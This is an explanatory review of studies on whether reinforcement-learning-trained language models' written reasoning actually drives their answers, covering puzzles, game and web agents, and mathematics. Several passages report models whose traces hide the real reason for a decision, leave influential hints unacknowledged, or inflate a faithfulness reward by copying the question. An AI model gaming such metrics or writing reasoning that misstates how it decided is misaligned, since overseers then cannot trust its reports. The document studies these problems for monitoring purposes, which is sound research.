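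Larger reasoning models often write this way. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) ran the truncation test sentence by sentence on three such models. They excluded traces where the model could already answer correctly without reasoning. In most of the rest, a single sentence took the model from uncertainty to its final answer. Gemma-4-26B typically reached that sentence after 13% to 23% of its tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Much of the later text was hedging and rechecking that didn't change the answer.

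When Scalena and colleagues altered 20% of the numbers before the decisive sentence in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition mathematics, the answer stayed the same in only 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they made the same change after that sentence. The comparison is slightly uneven because in the first case the model saw only the trace up to that sentence. A trace in which the probability of the answer jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 after 15% of the tokens would have a CIR of about 0.08. It would count as a low scorer in the puzzle experiment, even though the model would need its opening part to reach the answer.

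This flaw probably explains little about the worst puzzle results. A model that solves a problem and then checks it still writes out its working, so SR should be high, but those tasks scored low on both metrics. The direct-answer control also supports this conclusion. The flaw matters more for Qwen2.5-7B, where SR generally improved during training while CIR stayed close to zero on some tasks. Its traces on those tasks may contain early solutions followed by checks. Alternatively, the larger model may solve the puzzle in its forward passes and still write a readable account. The control that could distinguish these explanations was run only on the 3B model.

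Other truncation studies differ on how early models reach their final answers. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced early answers from Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions, mathematics, search queries and tool selection. Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. On about half of the multiple-choice questions, its answer stayed the same from before the first sentence of reasoning to the end. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, and likewise found that models kept writing without the text showing how confident they already were. On the problems in *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), by contrast, the model had the right answer after its first step in fewer than 5% of the trials that it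 eventually got right.

Task difficulty seems to account for much of this variation, so the choice of the 40 tasks matters. Yu and colleagues picked puzzles on which Qwen2.5-3B started with intermediate accuracy, so that it had room to learn and sometimes earned a reward. They dropped a task about time intervals because the model already scored 0.80. This selection is reasonable for studying learning, but it leaves out tasks that a small model could not solve at all without long reasoning.

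Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested the role of difficulty directly by running the inserted-mistake test on correct traces from Gemma-2-9B. The mistake led to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on GSM8K (where the model was 86.5% accurate), 22.3% on MMLU (74.8% accurate), and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks (57.9% accurate). On BIG-Bench Hard's multistep arithmetic problems, changing a number led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time.

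The GSM8K figure should be read with care, because Qwen-2.5-7B did very badly on those problems when it could not write at all. In Jia and Mu's test, the model could write more steps after the error, so it could recover from a bad step and still depend on writing. Even so, the trend suggests that puzzles of middling difficulty for a small model are not where written reasoning matters most. The rise in both metrics on the hard MATH problems fits this.

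*Correlation or Causation* (2025) reports a more favourable result for outcome training. It compares ordinary language models, models that learned from another model's traces, and models trained with RLVR, and finds that RLVR steadily strengthens the causal link from trace to answer during training. The puzzle results show that this does not happen on every task, though it may on some. These results do not depend on one version of the algorithm, since Yu and colleagues got equally uninformative traces when they repeated five tasks with Dr. GRPO, a variant that changes how GRPO normalises its updates.

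Model size has two opposing effects. Of the four models, Qwen2.5-1.5B did worst, with both metrics low on most tasks, while the 7B model more often wrote traces that a verifier could follow. But a larger model can also do more of a given puzzle in one forward pass, so it needs the trace less. These experiments stop at seven billion parameters and about a thousand tokens of reasoning, too small a range to show which effect dominates in frontier models.

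### Adding the metrics to the reward

Besides expert traces, Yu and colleagues tried adding either metric to the reward as a remedy. This doesn't require a stronger model to write the reasoning.

reward = outcome score + α · SR, or reward = outcome score + β · CIR

For the CIR version, they cut each trace at ten points instead of at every token to save computation. A weight of 1.0 worked best for both rewards. Each reward raised its own metric and generally the other too, while final accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary RLVR. Three further runs with the CIR reward gave similar final accuracy, although the model trained on outcomes alone learned faster at first. They did not repeat this check for SR because of the cost of calling the verifier.

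A model can inflate its SR by copying the question into its trace, since the verifier then has the question in both conditions. To test for this, Yu and colleagues devised a stricter version, SR−, which also deletes any paraphrase of the question from the trace before the verifier receives it. The reward-trained models still improved on SR−, so copying does not explain the whole gain.

The traces are mixed evidence for the CIR and SR rewards. On one task, the model must find the minimum number of swaps that makes a string of ones and zeros alternate. After training on outcomes alone, it described a plan without carrying it out. With the CIR reward, it produced two lists of three-digit numbers with no visible source and answered 557. With the SR reward, it counted ten swaps for each of the two possible patterns, then concluded that the answer was −1 because the counts were equal. Both traces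 are more concrete than the original plan, but neither makes sense. On mini_sudoku, the SR-trained model still only said it would deduce the missing numbers.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, which is that the added rewards carry no information about how to solve a task and so do not reliably improve accuracy where the base model starts near zero. Yet in their plain-language summary for ICML 2026, the machine-learning conference that accepted the work, they describe the remedies as restoring trustworthy reasoning without a loss of accuracy.

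A separate group later tested both rewards on another model and got worse results. In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026; the first author is a different Yu) trained Gemma-3-4B on two kinds of puzzle and tested it on five others. They also ran hint tests with wrong hints.

| Training of Gemma-3-4B | Average trace (tokens) | Accuracy on unseen tasks | Influential hints acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
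| None | 1,331 | 37.0% | 20.2% |
| Outcome reward | 1,890 | 41.8% | 18.8% |
| Outcome reward + CIR | 316 | 34.2% | 10.7% |
| Outcome reward + CRoS | 1,762 | 46.8% | 34.0% |

The CIR reward cut the traces to a sixth of their length under outcome training. A judge model rated only 31% of their steps as informative, compared with 52% under the outcome reward alone. The SR reward gave 43.8% accuracy on the unseen tasks, slightly higher than the outcome reward alone, but only 13.3% of the traces acknowledged the hint.

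The formula for CIR helps to explain the short traces. The score is high if the model remains unlikely to give its final answer at every point where its reasoning is cut off. The reward does not distinguish between two ways of achieving this. The model can reason in steps that the answer requires, or it can write so little useful reasoning that any cut leaves it guessing.

The length of the traces before training may explain why the two studies differ. Many of the Qwen traces were only a sentence or two long, and the 1.5B model's longer traces tended to have higher CIR (a correlation of 0.7), so writing out more steps was an easy way to raise it. Gemma's traces already averaged more tokens than the Qwen models could write. When a trace is long and its answer is settled, cutting is the easier way to raise CIR. The loss of accuracy also depended on the training data. When Gemma trained on only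 one of the two puzzles, the CIR reward led to higher accuracy on unseen tasks than the outcome reward did (43.4% versus 39.2%).

The alternative in *CRoS* shuffles the lines of a trace instead of deleting them, and rewards correct responses whose answer becomes less likely when the order is wrong. Since every line is still present, the model gains nothing by leaving information out. This reward produced the highest accuracy and the most open acknowledgement of hints. It also made the model more likely to follow a wrong hint, with a score of 0.218 against 0.139 after outcome training, and less likely to decline questions that had no answer. Yu, Chen and colleagues suggest that a model that relies more on its trace is also more easily influenced by whatever the trace contains.

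## Game and web agents: traces that shrink and repeat

The loan and puzzle models each gave a single answer, whereas an agent acts, observes the result and acts again, often for several turns before it learns whether it has succeeded. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models to play simple games this way. The rewards depended on results, and the models wrote less and less before each move.

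Most of the runs used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a chat model with only half a billion parameters. For each update, the model made 16 attempts at each of eight starting positions, with up to five turns and ten actions per attempt. Wang and colleagues scored each attempt as a whole and trained the model with either GRPO or Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that uses a second network to estimate the expected reward. They deducted 0.1 points if the model left out the tags around its reasoning or its answer, but they did not score the text between the tags.

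### Shorter traces in simple games

In Bandit, the model chooses between two slot-machine arms with names such as Dragon and Phoenix. One arm always pays 0.15. The other pays 1 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise, so it pays more on average. The model is prompted to guess from the names which arm pays more. In another version, the names are professions, and the risky arm has one that sounds risky, such as Engineer. Reversed Bandit swaps the payoffs, so the names are misleading.

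In Sokoban, the player pushes a box across a small grid onto a target. The player cannot pull the box back, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In FrozenLake, the player crosses a grid of ice to a goal without falling into a hole, and two moves out of three slip sideways.

| Mean length (tokens) | Step 0 | Step 100 | Step 200 | Agent without traces, step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 66.0 | 25.6 | 17.6 | 12.4 |
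| Reversed Bandit | 68.8 | 33.7 | 30.7 | 13.0 |
| Sokoban | 307.1 | 104.6 | 89.5 | 60.0 |

The agents without traces still had counts of 12 to 60 tokens, so the count seems to include the answer. If it does, the ordinary Bandit agent ended training with only about five tokens of reasoning. Traces shrank by 55% on the reversed game, compared with 73% on the ordinary one. Wang and colleagues infer that reasoning persists longer when the task is harder, but two versions of one game are weak evidence for that.

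Both kinds of agent were tested on 256 prompts per game to find out whether the traces helped. The Bandit test used professions the agents had not seen in training.

| Trained on | Tested on | With traces | Without traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Bandit | 100% | 81.25% |
| Bandit | Reversed Bandit | 67.58% | 56.25% |
| Sokoban | Sokoban | 21.48% | 20.73% |
| Sokoban | Sokoban with new symbols | 18.75% | 26.17% |
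| Sokoban | Larger Sokoban | 2.34% | 2.73% |
| Sokoban | FrozenLake | 19.92% | 19.53% |

The reasoning traces clearly helped on Bandit, which is surprising because so little of them remained. They may have helped early in training, when they were longer, or a few words may be enough to connect a new profession with risk. Deleting the traces from the trained agent would have helped distinguish these explanations, but *RAGEN* reports no such test.

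On Sokoban, the two agents' scores differed by about two puzzles out of 256. The agent without traces did better when the symbols changed, though the margin was about as large as chance could plausibly produce.

Neither agent played Sokoban well, however. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on a search program's moves, with no reasoning included, and it solved 74.6% of its Sokoban puzzles. So a language model can play this version of Sokoban fairly well without written reasoning. The outcome-trained agents didn't learn to make such moves, and their reasoning didn't make up for it.

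### When luck earns the reward

Wang and colleagues suspect that the traces faded because rewards in multi-turn games are sparse and arrive late. With such rewards, sound reasoning and lucky trial and error often receive the same score.

In their Sokoban example, the box starts directly above the player, and the target is up and to the right of the box. The model writes that it has reached the target and needs to push it, then chooses right, right and up. The first two moves run into a wall, and the third happens to push the box into the square beside the target. On the next turn, the model plans to push a box on its left, where there is none. This move takes it to the side of the box opposite the target, and on the third turn it pushes the box onto the target. GRPO then gives every token in the attempt the same positive advantage, including those in both mistaken plans.

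This conjecture explains why training might fail to improve the reasoning, but it does not fit the trace lengths very well. Bandit has a single decision and an immediate reward, yet its traces shrank the most. Sokoban's reward is not especially sparse either, because the player loses 0.1 for every action and gains 1 for each box put on a target.

*RAGEN* also offers a simpler explanation: shallow strategies may be good enough in games with few actions. That seems more likely for Bandit. Once the model has learned which kind of name earns more reward, it can answer with one word, much as the loan model could decide from one word in the application. But the loan model still wrote about 300 tokens after training, and neither explanation accounts for why the game agents shortened their traces and the loan model did not.

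The wording also became repetitive. Before training, the model offered various theories about what dragons and phoenixes stand for, such as speed and creativity for the phoenix. By step 150, it wrote variations on "My initial intention is to pick arm Dragon" and gave no reason. Wang and colleagues call this pattern an "Echo Trap". In several runs, performance later collapsed too, with some warning in the rewards. On FrozenLake with PPO, the spread of rewards among attempts at the same position fell sharply around step 40, but the average reward did not collapse until about step 90.

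### Variety within an input and across inputs

Developers often monitor such training through entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a model's text is. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), by many of the same researchers, argues that entropy misses an important kind of failure, in which a model's text can differ each time it sees the same board but doesn't depend on the board.

They separate the two kinds of variety with a standard identity from information theory:

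H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

X is everything in the model's context before it starts reasoning on a given turn, and Z is the trace. H(Z) is the total variety of traces. H(Z | X) is the variety that remains when the input is fixed, and the mutual information I(X; Z) is how much the trace depends on the input. H(Z | X) and I(X; Z) can each be high or low, which gives four regimes.

Suppose there are four equally likely boards, and the model chooses evenly among whatever traces it has for a board.

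| Regime | What the model writes | H(Z given X) | I(X; Z) | H(Z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse reasoning | Four traces for each board, all specific to it | 2 bits | 2 bits | 4 bits |
| Template collapse | The same four traces for every board | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Compressed reasoning | One trace for each board, specific to it | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Low-entropy collapse | One trace for all boards | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

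The usual entropy measures track H(Z | X), which is 2 bits in both of the first two rows, so they can't distinguish those cases. Total entropy isn't enough either, because it is the same for template collapse and compressed reasoning. The late Bandit traces in *RAGEN* look more like low-entropy collapse, which an entropy monitor would detect.

### Matching a trace to its prompt

Nobody can calculate the mutual information of long texts exactly, so *RAGEN-2* estimates it with a retrieval test. The model writes traces for P prompts. For each trace, the test computes the probability the model assigns to that text after each of the P prompts, then picks the prompt that gives the highest probability. Retrieval accuracy is the share of traces for which the test picks the true prompt. If traces carry no information about their prompts, accuracy falls to chance, 1/P, which is 1.56% with 64 prompts.

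This invented example has three boards and one trace from each. Each number is the natural log of a trace's probability, so values closer to zero mean a better fit.

| Trace | After board 1 | After board 2 | After board 3 | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board 1: "The box is left of the target, so push right." | −10 | −16 | −15 | Board 1 |
| Board 2: "The box is below the target, so push up." | −17 | −11 | −16 | Board 2 |
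| Board 3: "I will move the box to the target." | −8.1 | −8.0 | −8.2 | Board 2 |

The test matches two of the three traces correctly, an accuracy of two thirds, compared with one third by chance. The mismatched trace is the most probable text of all, but it would fit any board.

A second estimate takes the trace's log-probability under its own prompt and subtracts the logarithm of its average probability across all the prompts. The first trace scores 1.09, close to the maximum of ln 3 ≈ 1.10, and the third scores −0.10. Wang and colleagues usually divide this figure by the number of tokens and standardise it. A short trace can then score higher than a long one that identifies its board equally well, which makes this estimate, unlike retrieval accuracy, hard to compare across a run in which traces are shrinking.

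Neither version measures the quality of the reasoning. The loan model usually began by restating the application, so its traces would probably pass the retrieval test even though they never included the real reason for the decision. The puzzle traces that copied out a list of matrix operations without performing them would probably pass too. Mutual information can be high even when the model does not use the reasoning, although a low value is still a sign that something has gone wrong.

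The main *RAGEN-2* experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B on Sokoban, FrozenLake and two kinds of mathematics problem. Without countermeasures, retrieval accuracy fell early in training, before the success rate did, while H(Z | X) stayed high. Checking the format would not have revealed the problem, since some runs had near-perfect formatting but low mutual information.

### The proposed cause

*RAGEN-2* traces template collapse to prompts on which all the attempts earn similar rewards. Training maximises a sum of three terms:

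average advantage − λ_KL × (divergence from the original model) + λ_H × (entropy)

The second term is the familiar drift penalty, or KL penalty, and the third is a bonus for varied output. The two λs set the weights of these terms.

When all 16 attempts at a board earn the same score, the first term teaches the model nothing. More generally, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the size of the task gradient, which is the part of the update that comes from reward:

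‖g_task(x)‖ ≤ √Var(R | X = x) × C

Var(R | X = x) is the variance of rewards among attempts at prompt x, and C depends on the typical size of the log-probability gradients. If the variance is small, so is the task gradient.

The KL and entropy terms do not depend on the reward, so they stay at full strength even when reward variance is low. Wang and colleagues sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance and measured the gradients. The task gradient grew steadily with reward variance, while the combined KL and entropy gradient stayed flat. They conclude that on low-variance prompts the KL and entropy terms dominate the update and push all traces the same way, regardless of the board. If the model starts drawing a fraction α of its traces from a template shared by all prompts, the mutual information between prompt and trace falls to at most (1 − α) times its former value.

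The measurements support the first half of this account, and other research suggests that low reward variance is common. In *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared agents before and after their developers' full post-training, giving each model 128 attempts per task. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the share of tasks that Gemma-4-31B solved on some attempts but not others fell from 87.6% to 30.0% after post-training. The share it always solved rose from zero to 26.0%, and the share it never solved rose from 12.4% to 44.0%. A pass-or-fail reward has variance p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success, so the variance is zero when a model always or never succeeds. But the researchers switched off the models' thinking mode in their main comparison, so it provides no evidence about what happens to traces.

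The second half of the account is weaker. A KL penalty pulls the model towards its original version, whose traces do respond to the input. *RAGEN-2* proves in an appendix that a model close enough to the original in KL divergence must have similar mutual information, although the bound is too loose for practical use. In another appendix, it reports that mutual information stayed stable in runs that used KL or entropy regularisation as the countermeasure, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that these terms erase it.

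GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, which largely cancels the shrinkage at low variance unless all the rewards are identical. Wang and colleagues show that under GRPO, low variance instead makes the updates noisier. Perhaps low-variance prompts provide no training signal that ties the model's trace to the board, so noisy updates can make the trace drift away from it.

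The most direct test trained four separate Sokoban agents, each on one quarter of the prompts as ranked by reward variance.

| Prompts used for training | Success | Mutual information estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Highest variance | 21.1% | 0.95 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 |
| Lowest variance | 11.0% | 0.73 |

*RAGEN-2* describes both columns as falling steadily, though success is level between the last two rows. The drop in success is expected, because an agent learns less from prompts whose rewards barely vary. The drop in mutual information is more informative, because it shows that the choice of prompts affects how much the traces depend on the board.

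### Filtering prompts by reward variance

If low-variance prompts cause the damage, training can skip them. *RAGEN-2* ranks the prompts in each batch by reward variance and keeps the smallest set that accounts for 90% of the total. With variances of 6, 3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it would keep only the first two prompts. On Sokoban, it kept an average of 3.2 out of 8 prompts. *RAGEN* had already found that a similar filter delayed or prevented collapse.

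The next table gives the best success rate during training, first without the filter and then with it. FrozenLake is much easier here than in *RAGEN* because only 2% of moves go in an unintended direction. In Countdown, the agent must write an arithmetic expression that equals a target number.

| Model and algorithm | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Mathematics questions | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
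| Qwen2.5-3B, PPO | 12.9 → 28.9% | 67.0 → 77.9% | 92.6 → 93.2% | 97.9 → 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 12.1 → 21.1% | 70.9 → 67.9% | 91.2 → 92.4% | 95.7 → 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Dr. GRPO | 12.1 → 11.7% | 23.2 → 23.8% | 91.2 → 92.6% | 96.5 → 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 42.4 → 47.3% | 85.0 → 84.4% | 84.0 → 95.7% | 97.7 → 98.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, PPO | 24.4 → 43.2% | 84.6 → 84.4% | 86.1 → 89.8% | 99.2 → 98.0% |

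Filtering raised the best score in 30 of the 40 combinations of model, algorithm and task that Wang and colleagues report, lowered it in eight and made no difference in two. Many of the changes are too small to mean much on 512 test prompts. The largest gain, from 19.5% to 79.0%, came from a model that played FrozenLake from images.

Filtering did worst in another FrozenLake run with GRPO, where it lowered performance by five points. Reward variance was similar across prompts in that run, so the filter discarded useful data almost at random. Filtering also stopped helping when 80% or more of the moves on the ice were random, since the variance then came mostly from chance. Wang and colleagues suggest checking how much the variance differs between prompts before filtering.

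Some of the Sokoban gain may not need filtering. With 16 attempts at each of eight boards, the filter raised success from 15.6% to 23.6%. When the agent made four attempts at each of 32 boards, for the same total of 128, it reached 24.2% without a filter and 27.4% with one.

### How closely mutual information tracks success

*RAGEN-2* finds that mutual information is a better guide to performance than entropy. Across runs that varied the KL penalty, the entropy bonus and the filter, the best mutual information estimate had a rank correlation of +0.39 with success, while the entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14. A correlation of +0.39 is modest, and part of it may come from the filter, which often raises both mutual information and success without one having to cause the other.

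In some individual runs, success did not track mutual information or retrieval accuracy. Wang and colleagues filtered attempts instead of prompts, keeping the eight best and eight worst for each board. Success rose from 12.9% to 16.8%, while the mutual information estimate fell from 0.83 to 0.20. In a comparison of filtering rules, the run with the highest success rate reached 45% success and 36% retrieval accuracy, compared with 17% and 54% without a filter. Selecting prompts by trace length produced the highest retrieval accuracy of any rule (91%), but success peaked at 16% and the run later collapsed.

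A developer could therefore use falling mutual information as a reason to read the traces, but should not treat it as a measure of how well the agent performs.

Trace length is an even less reliable sign of template collapse. *RAGEN-2* calls shortening a behavioural signature of collapse and shows it in eight training runs, but one of those is a Sokoban run with the filter on, and the filter should have kept the traces informative. A model can also shorten its reasoning and still describe what matters about the board, for example by writing "box left of target, push right".

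Short traces can also make sense when the work is routine. *Reason to Play* (2026) follows DeepSeek V3.2 through the first 210 steps of a puzzle game. The model wrote long traces at the start of each attempt and when something new happened, then short ones while it carried out its plan. Average trace length could therefore fall simply because an agent meets fewer surprises as it learns. To detect collapse, a developer would have to check whether the trace still lengthens, or at least changes, when the situation changes.

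### Shrinking traces in other groups' experiments

Other groups have found shrinking or repetitive traces in their own systems, but their evidence is mostly about length and wording. Most of the mutual information estimates still come from *RAGEN-2*.

The closest parallel is an older paper, *GTR* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which trained models that take both images and text to play a card game. The player builds a formula piece by piece to equal 24, and the reward depended only on actions. The models began to write the same thought in different situations, such as that they should append "10" to the formula, and then made the corresponding invalid move. A larger, 13-billion-parameter model did the same, and doubling the training to 30,000 steps did not help.

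Having another model score the thoughts raised the rewards somewhat but not the success rate. Using a corrector, based on GPT-4o with access to tools, to rewrite each faulty thought for the agent to imitate did work. Like the expert traces in the puzzle experiment, the corrections supplied reasoning the agent had not found on its own.

In *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025), a model reads several candidate solutions to a problem and produces a final answer. During outcome-based training, its reasoning quickly shrank, often to just the placeholder text from its instructions, as also happened in one of the puzzle runs. A version trained to answer without reasoning first was only slightly less accurate. The candidate solutions already contain most of the reasoning, so the model has little to add.

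Sometimes long traces go with worse results. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) trained a model to propose research ideas, which a program then carried out. Ideas that followed the longest thinking were less likely to run successfully than those that followed the shortest, probably because they were more complicated. If failed ideas receive less reward, the covariance formula from the loan discussion predicts that long thinking will become rarer, as it did here. Late in training, 119 of 128 sampled ideas were versions of the same two. The model had learned to propose ideas that were easy to implement, which took little thought.

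*LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) reports a similar pattern in non-agent tasks. During training, answers without reasoning improved faster than answers with it, and average length fell sharply after about 70 steps.

Visible reasoning can also shrink before reinforcement learning begins. *MIMESIS* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to simulate the users that other agents practise on. The original model wrote a median of 540 words before answering and scored 60.7 on one test. Supervised training cut the median to 56 words and the score to 25.7. Reinforcement learning then cut the median to one word but raised the score to 36.0. When the supervised data included written thoughts, the final model wrote 583 words and scored 63.0.

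### Web and robot agents whose traces grow

Sparse rewards do not always have this effect. In *WebAgent-R1*, Wei, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained agents to complete tasks on realistic websites, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure at the end. This reward is as sparse and delayed as any in the games. Supervised training on demonstrations brought Qwen2.5-3B's success rate to 20.0%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 33.9%.

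The total text per task rose sharply at first, partly because the agent took more turns, then levelled off and later rose a little more. While the total was level, the number of turns fell, so the agent must have been writing more per turn.

*OpenWebRL* (2026) also found that web agents wrote more at each step as training went on. The longest responses tended to summarise what had happened so far or to plan another attempt after a failure. Reinforcement learning amplified these habits, which were already present early in training. Longer text isn't necessarily better, since an agent stuck on a broken page could write one retry plan after another without making progress.

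In *$R^3$* (2026), a robot-control model first learned a fixed format for its reasoning and then trained by reinforcement learning. On the 30 scenes the researchers examined, reinforcement learning made the traces fuller and more responsive to the state of the scene, although they still followed a rigid template. Formulaic wording can therefore coexist with content that varies. A retrieval test could distinguish such traces from template collapse, but a reader who noticed only the repeated phrasing might not.

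The contrast between websites and grid games may come partly from what the agent can see at each turn. A Sokoban board shows everything that matters for the next move, so notes about earlier turns add little. *WebAgent-R1* replaces earlier web pages with a short placeholder to save memory, so the agent keeps only the current page and a record of its own actions. If it needs a price or a name from an earlier page, its own writing may be the only place to find it.

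## Mathematics and image tasks: why traces lengthen or shorten

The best-known case of traces growing under outcome rewards is DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose accuracy and response length rose together. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the growth as "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". It also reports an "aha moment" in training, when the model suddenly began using the word "wait" more often in its reflections.

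At least one external change affected response length. DeepSeek capped responses at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 training steps and at 65,536 for the remaining 2,200. Length and accuracy both jumped when DeepSeek raised the cap, so some responses had probably been hitting the lower limit.

DeepSeek later toned down its descriptions of the model as human-like in response to peer review for *Nature*, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. *DeepSeek-R1* cautions that the finished R1's vivid first-person style mostly reflects its developers' choices.

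In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) challenged the early interpretation of the curve. They gave 500 competition problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, R1-Zero's base model, and found that it wrote "aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero reflected on its work more often, but this did not necessarily make its answers more accurate. They also found a bias in GRPO that can lengthen responses whether or not the extra text helps.

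### Dividing by length

In the version of GRPO that Liu and colleagues analyse, the update for each response is an average over its tokens:

(A_i / |o_i|) · Σ_t ∇ log π(o_t | q, o_<t)

Here |o_i| is the number of tokens in response i. If a wrong response has an advantage of −1, each token receives −0.01 when the response is 100 tokens long, but only −0.001 when it is 1,000 tokens long. Liu and colleagues propose dividing by the same constant for every response instead of |o_i|. The table uses 1,000.

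| Response | Advantage | Per token, divided by own length | Per token, divided by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −1 | −0.01 | −0.001 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −1 | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| Right, 100 tokens | +1 | +0.01 | +0.001 |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | +1 | +0.001 | +0.001 |

Training penalises both wrong responses, but it penalises each token of the long one only a tenth as much, so long wrong answers become more likely relative to short ones. Among right answers, the bias favours short ones.

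The proposed algorithm, Dr. GRPO, also stops dividing the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Responses grew along with the reward in both runs, but under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off. Dr. GRPO limited this later growth and made wrong answers much shorter on test problems, without hurting accuracy. Only part of the growth was therefore an artefact of the algorithm. Because Liu and colleagues removed both divisions at once, the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from removing the division by length.

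It is also unclear how much the bias contributed to R1-Zero's curve. The GRPO formula printed in *DeepSeek-R1* does not divide by length, although the original version in *DeepSeekMath* does. The bias may matter more for attempts to reproduce the curve, since Liu and colleagues found the same division in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, including two from projects that had reported similar growth.

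### Wrong answers and longer responses

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, argue that response length depends on whether the model is mostly failing or mostly succeeding. Their main analysis concerns PPO, which spreads credit for the final reward backwards through the response. The setting λ controls how quickly that credit fades. At the common value of 0.95, the credit falls to 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, of its initial value by the time it reaches a token 100 places before the end.

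Let R be the final reward minus the reward that PPO's second network expected just before the end. For a long response, the credits add up to about R/(1 − λ), which is 20R, however long the response is. PPO implementations then average over all T tokens:

average loss ≈ −R / (T(1 − λ))

If R is −0.5, the loss is about 0.01 for a 1,000-token response and 0.001 for a 10,000-token one. If R is +1, the losses are −0.02 and −0.002. Training minimises the loss, so Fatemi and colleagues conclude that it favours long responses when the model fails and short ones when it succeeds.

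One test of this used four olympiad problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model never solved. The model was a distilled version of R1, trained to imitate the larger model's traces. Every response earned −0.5, and the loss fell as the responses lengthened. With a constant negative reward, the formula gives a lower loss whenever responses lengthen, whatever the reason, so this correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The growth itself is more informative because no response was ever right, so longer traces can't have become more common by being more accurate. One plausible cause is that PPO concentrates the penalty on the last few dozen tokens, including the one that ends the response.

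GRPO behaves differently from PPO on impossible problems. If every response fails, only the penalty for drifting from the original model remains. When Fatemi and colleagues trained the same model with GRPO on four olympiad problems, its responses shrank to fewer than 80 tokens, probably because short responses incur a smaller drift penalty. R1-Zero was trained with GRPO, so the PPO result does not directly explain why its responses grew longer.

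For problems that the model sometimes solves, Fatemi and colleagues argue that a negative advantage in GRPO makes the model less likely to stop where a wrong response stopped. It does make the final token less likely, but it also makes every earlier choice to keep writing less likely. The argument therefore doesn't show whether the average length will rise or fall.

Their experiments with solvable problems are more persuasive. They trained a model on three sets of four competition problems, which it initially solved 37.5%, 25% and 16% of the time. Under both PPO and GRPO, responses became shorter as accuracy improved. They then trained two distilled models with PPO on eight difficult MATH problems.

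| Test | 1.5B model: length | 1.5B model: accuracy | 7B model: length | 7B model: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 4,842 → 1,965 | 84.2 → 81.0% | 3,718 → 2,041 | 92.9 → 90.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 12,104 → 6,752 | 32.5 → 30.0% | 10,510 → 6,632 | 53.3 → 51.7% |
| AMC 2023 | 7,847 → 2,936 | 70.6 → 69.4% | 5,674 → 3,220 | 89.4 → 88.1% |
| MMLU science questions | 2,597 → 821 | 40.6 → 53.1% | 1,093 → 701 | 50.7 → 58.1% |

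Fatemi and colleagues report that accuracy held steady or improved on average, but this is only because science scores rose. Accuracy fell by about one to three points on all three mathematics tests. That loss is small for responses that were 37% to 63% shorter, which suggests that much of the original text was unnecessary.

They also report that right answers tend to be much shorter than wrong ones. On MATH-500, the 1.5B model averaged 3,518 tokens when right and 11,519 when wrong. This doesn't show that brevity helps, since a hard problem can make a response both longer and more likely to be wrong. GRPO compares responses to the same question, so what matters is whether longer attempts at that question do better than shorter ones.

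### When longer answers earn more reward

The covariance formula that Soubki and colleagues applied to other traits should also apply to response length if the algorithm has no built-in preference about length. Average length should rise if longer responses to the same question tend to score higher, and fall if they tend to score lower.

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2026) presents a small example in which longer responses score higher. A model sees 50 inputs, each +1 or −1, and must give their product. In its initial training data, some examples contain only the inputs and the answer, while others also show the running product after each input. The model soon learns to calculate step by step, but when it answers immediately, it does no better than guessing. It writes long responses about as often as they appeared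 in the data.

Suppose a quarter of responses are long. Out of 200 samples, all 50 long responses are correct, and about 75 of the 150 short ones are correct by luck. If developers train only on the correct responses, 50 of those 125, or 40%, are long. The next two rounds raise the share to about 57% and 73%. The odds of a long response double each round, even though the reward does not depend on length.

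The improvement can look even more sudden if the model always picks its most likely next token. Let p be the share of long responses. Every long response begins with the first input, and so do half of the short ones, by chance. After writing that symbol, the model is therefore in a long response with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)/2)

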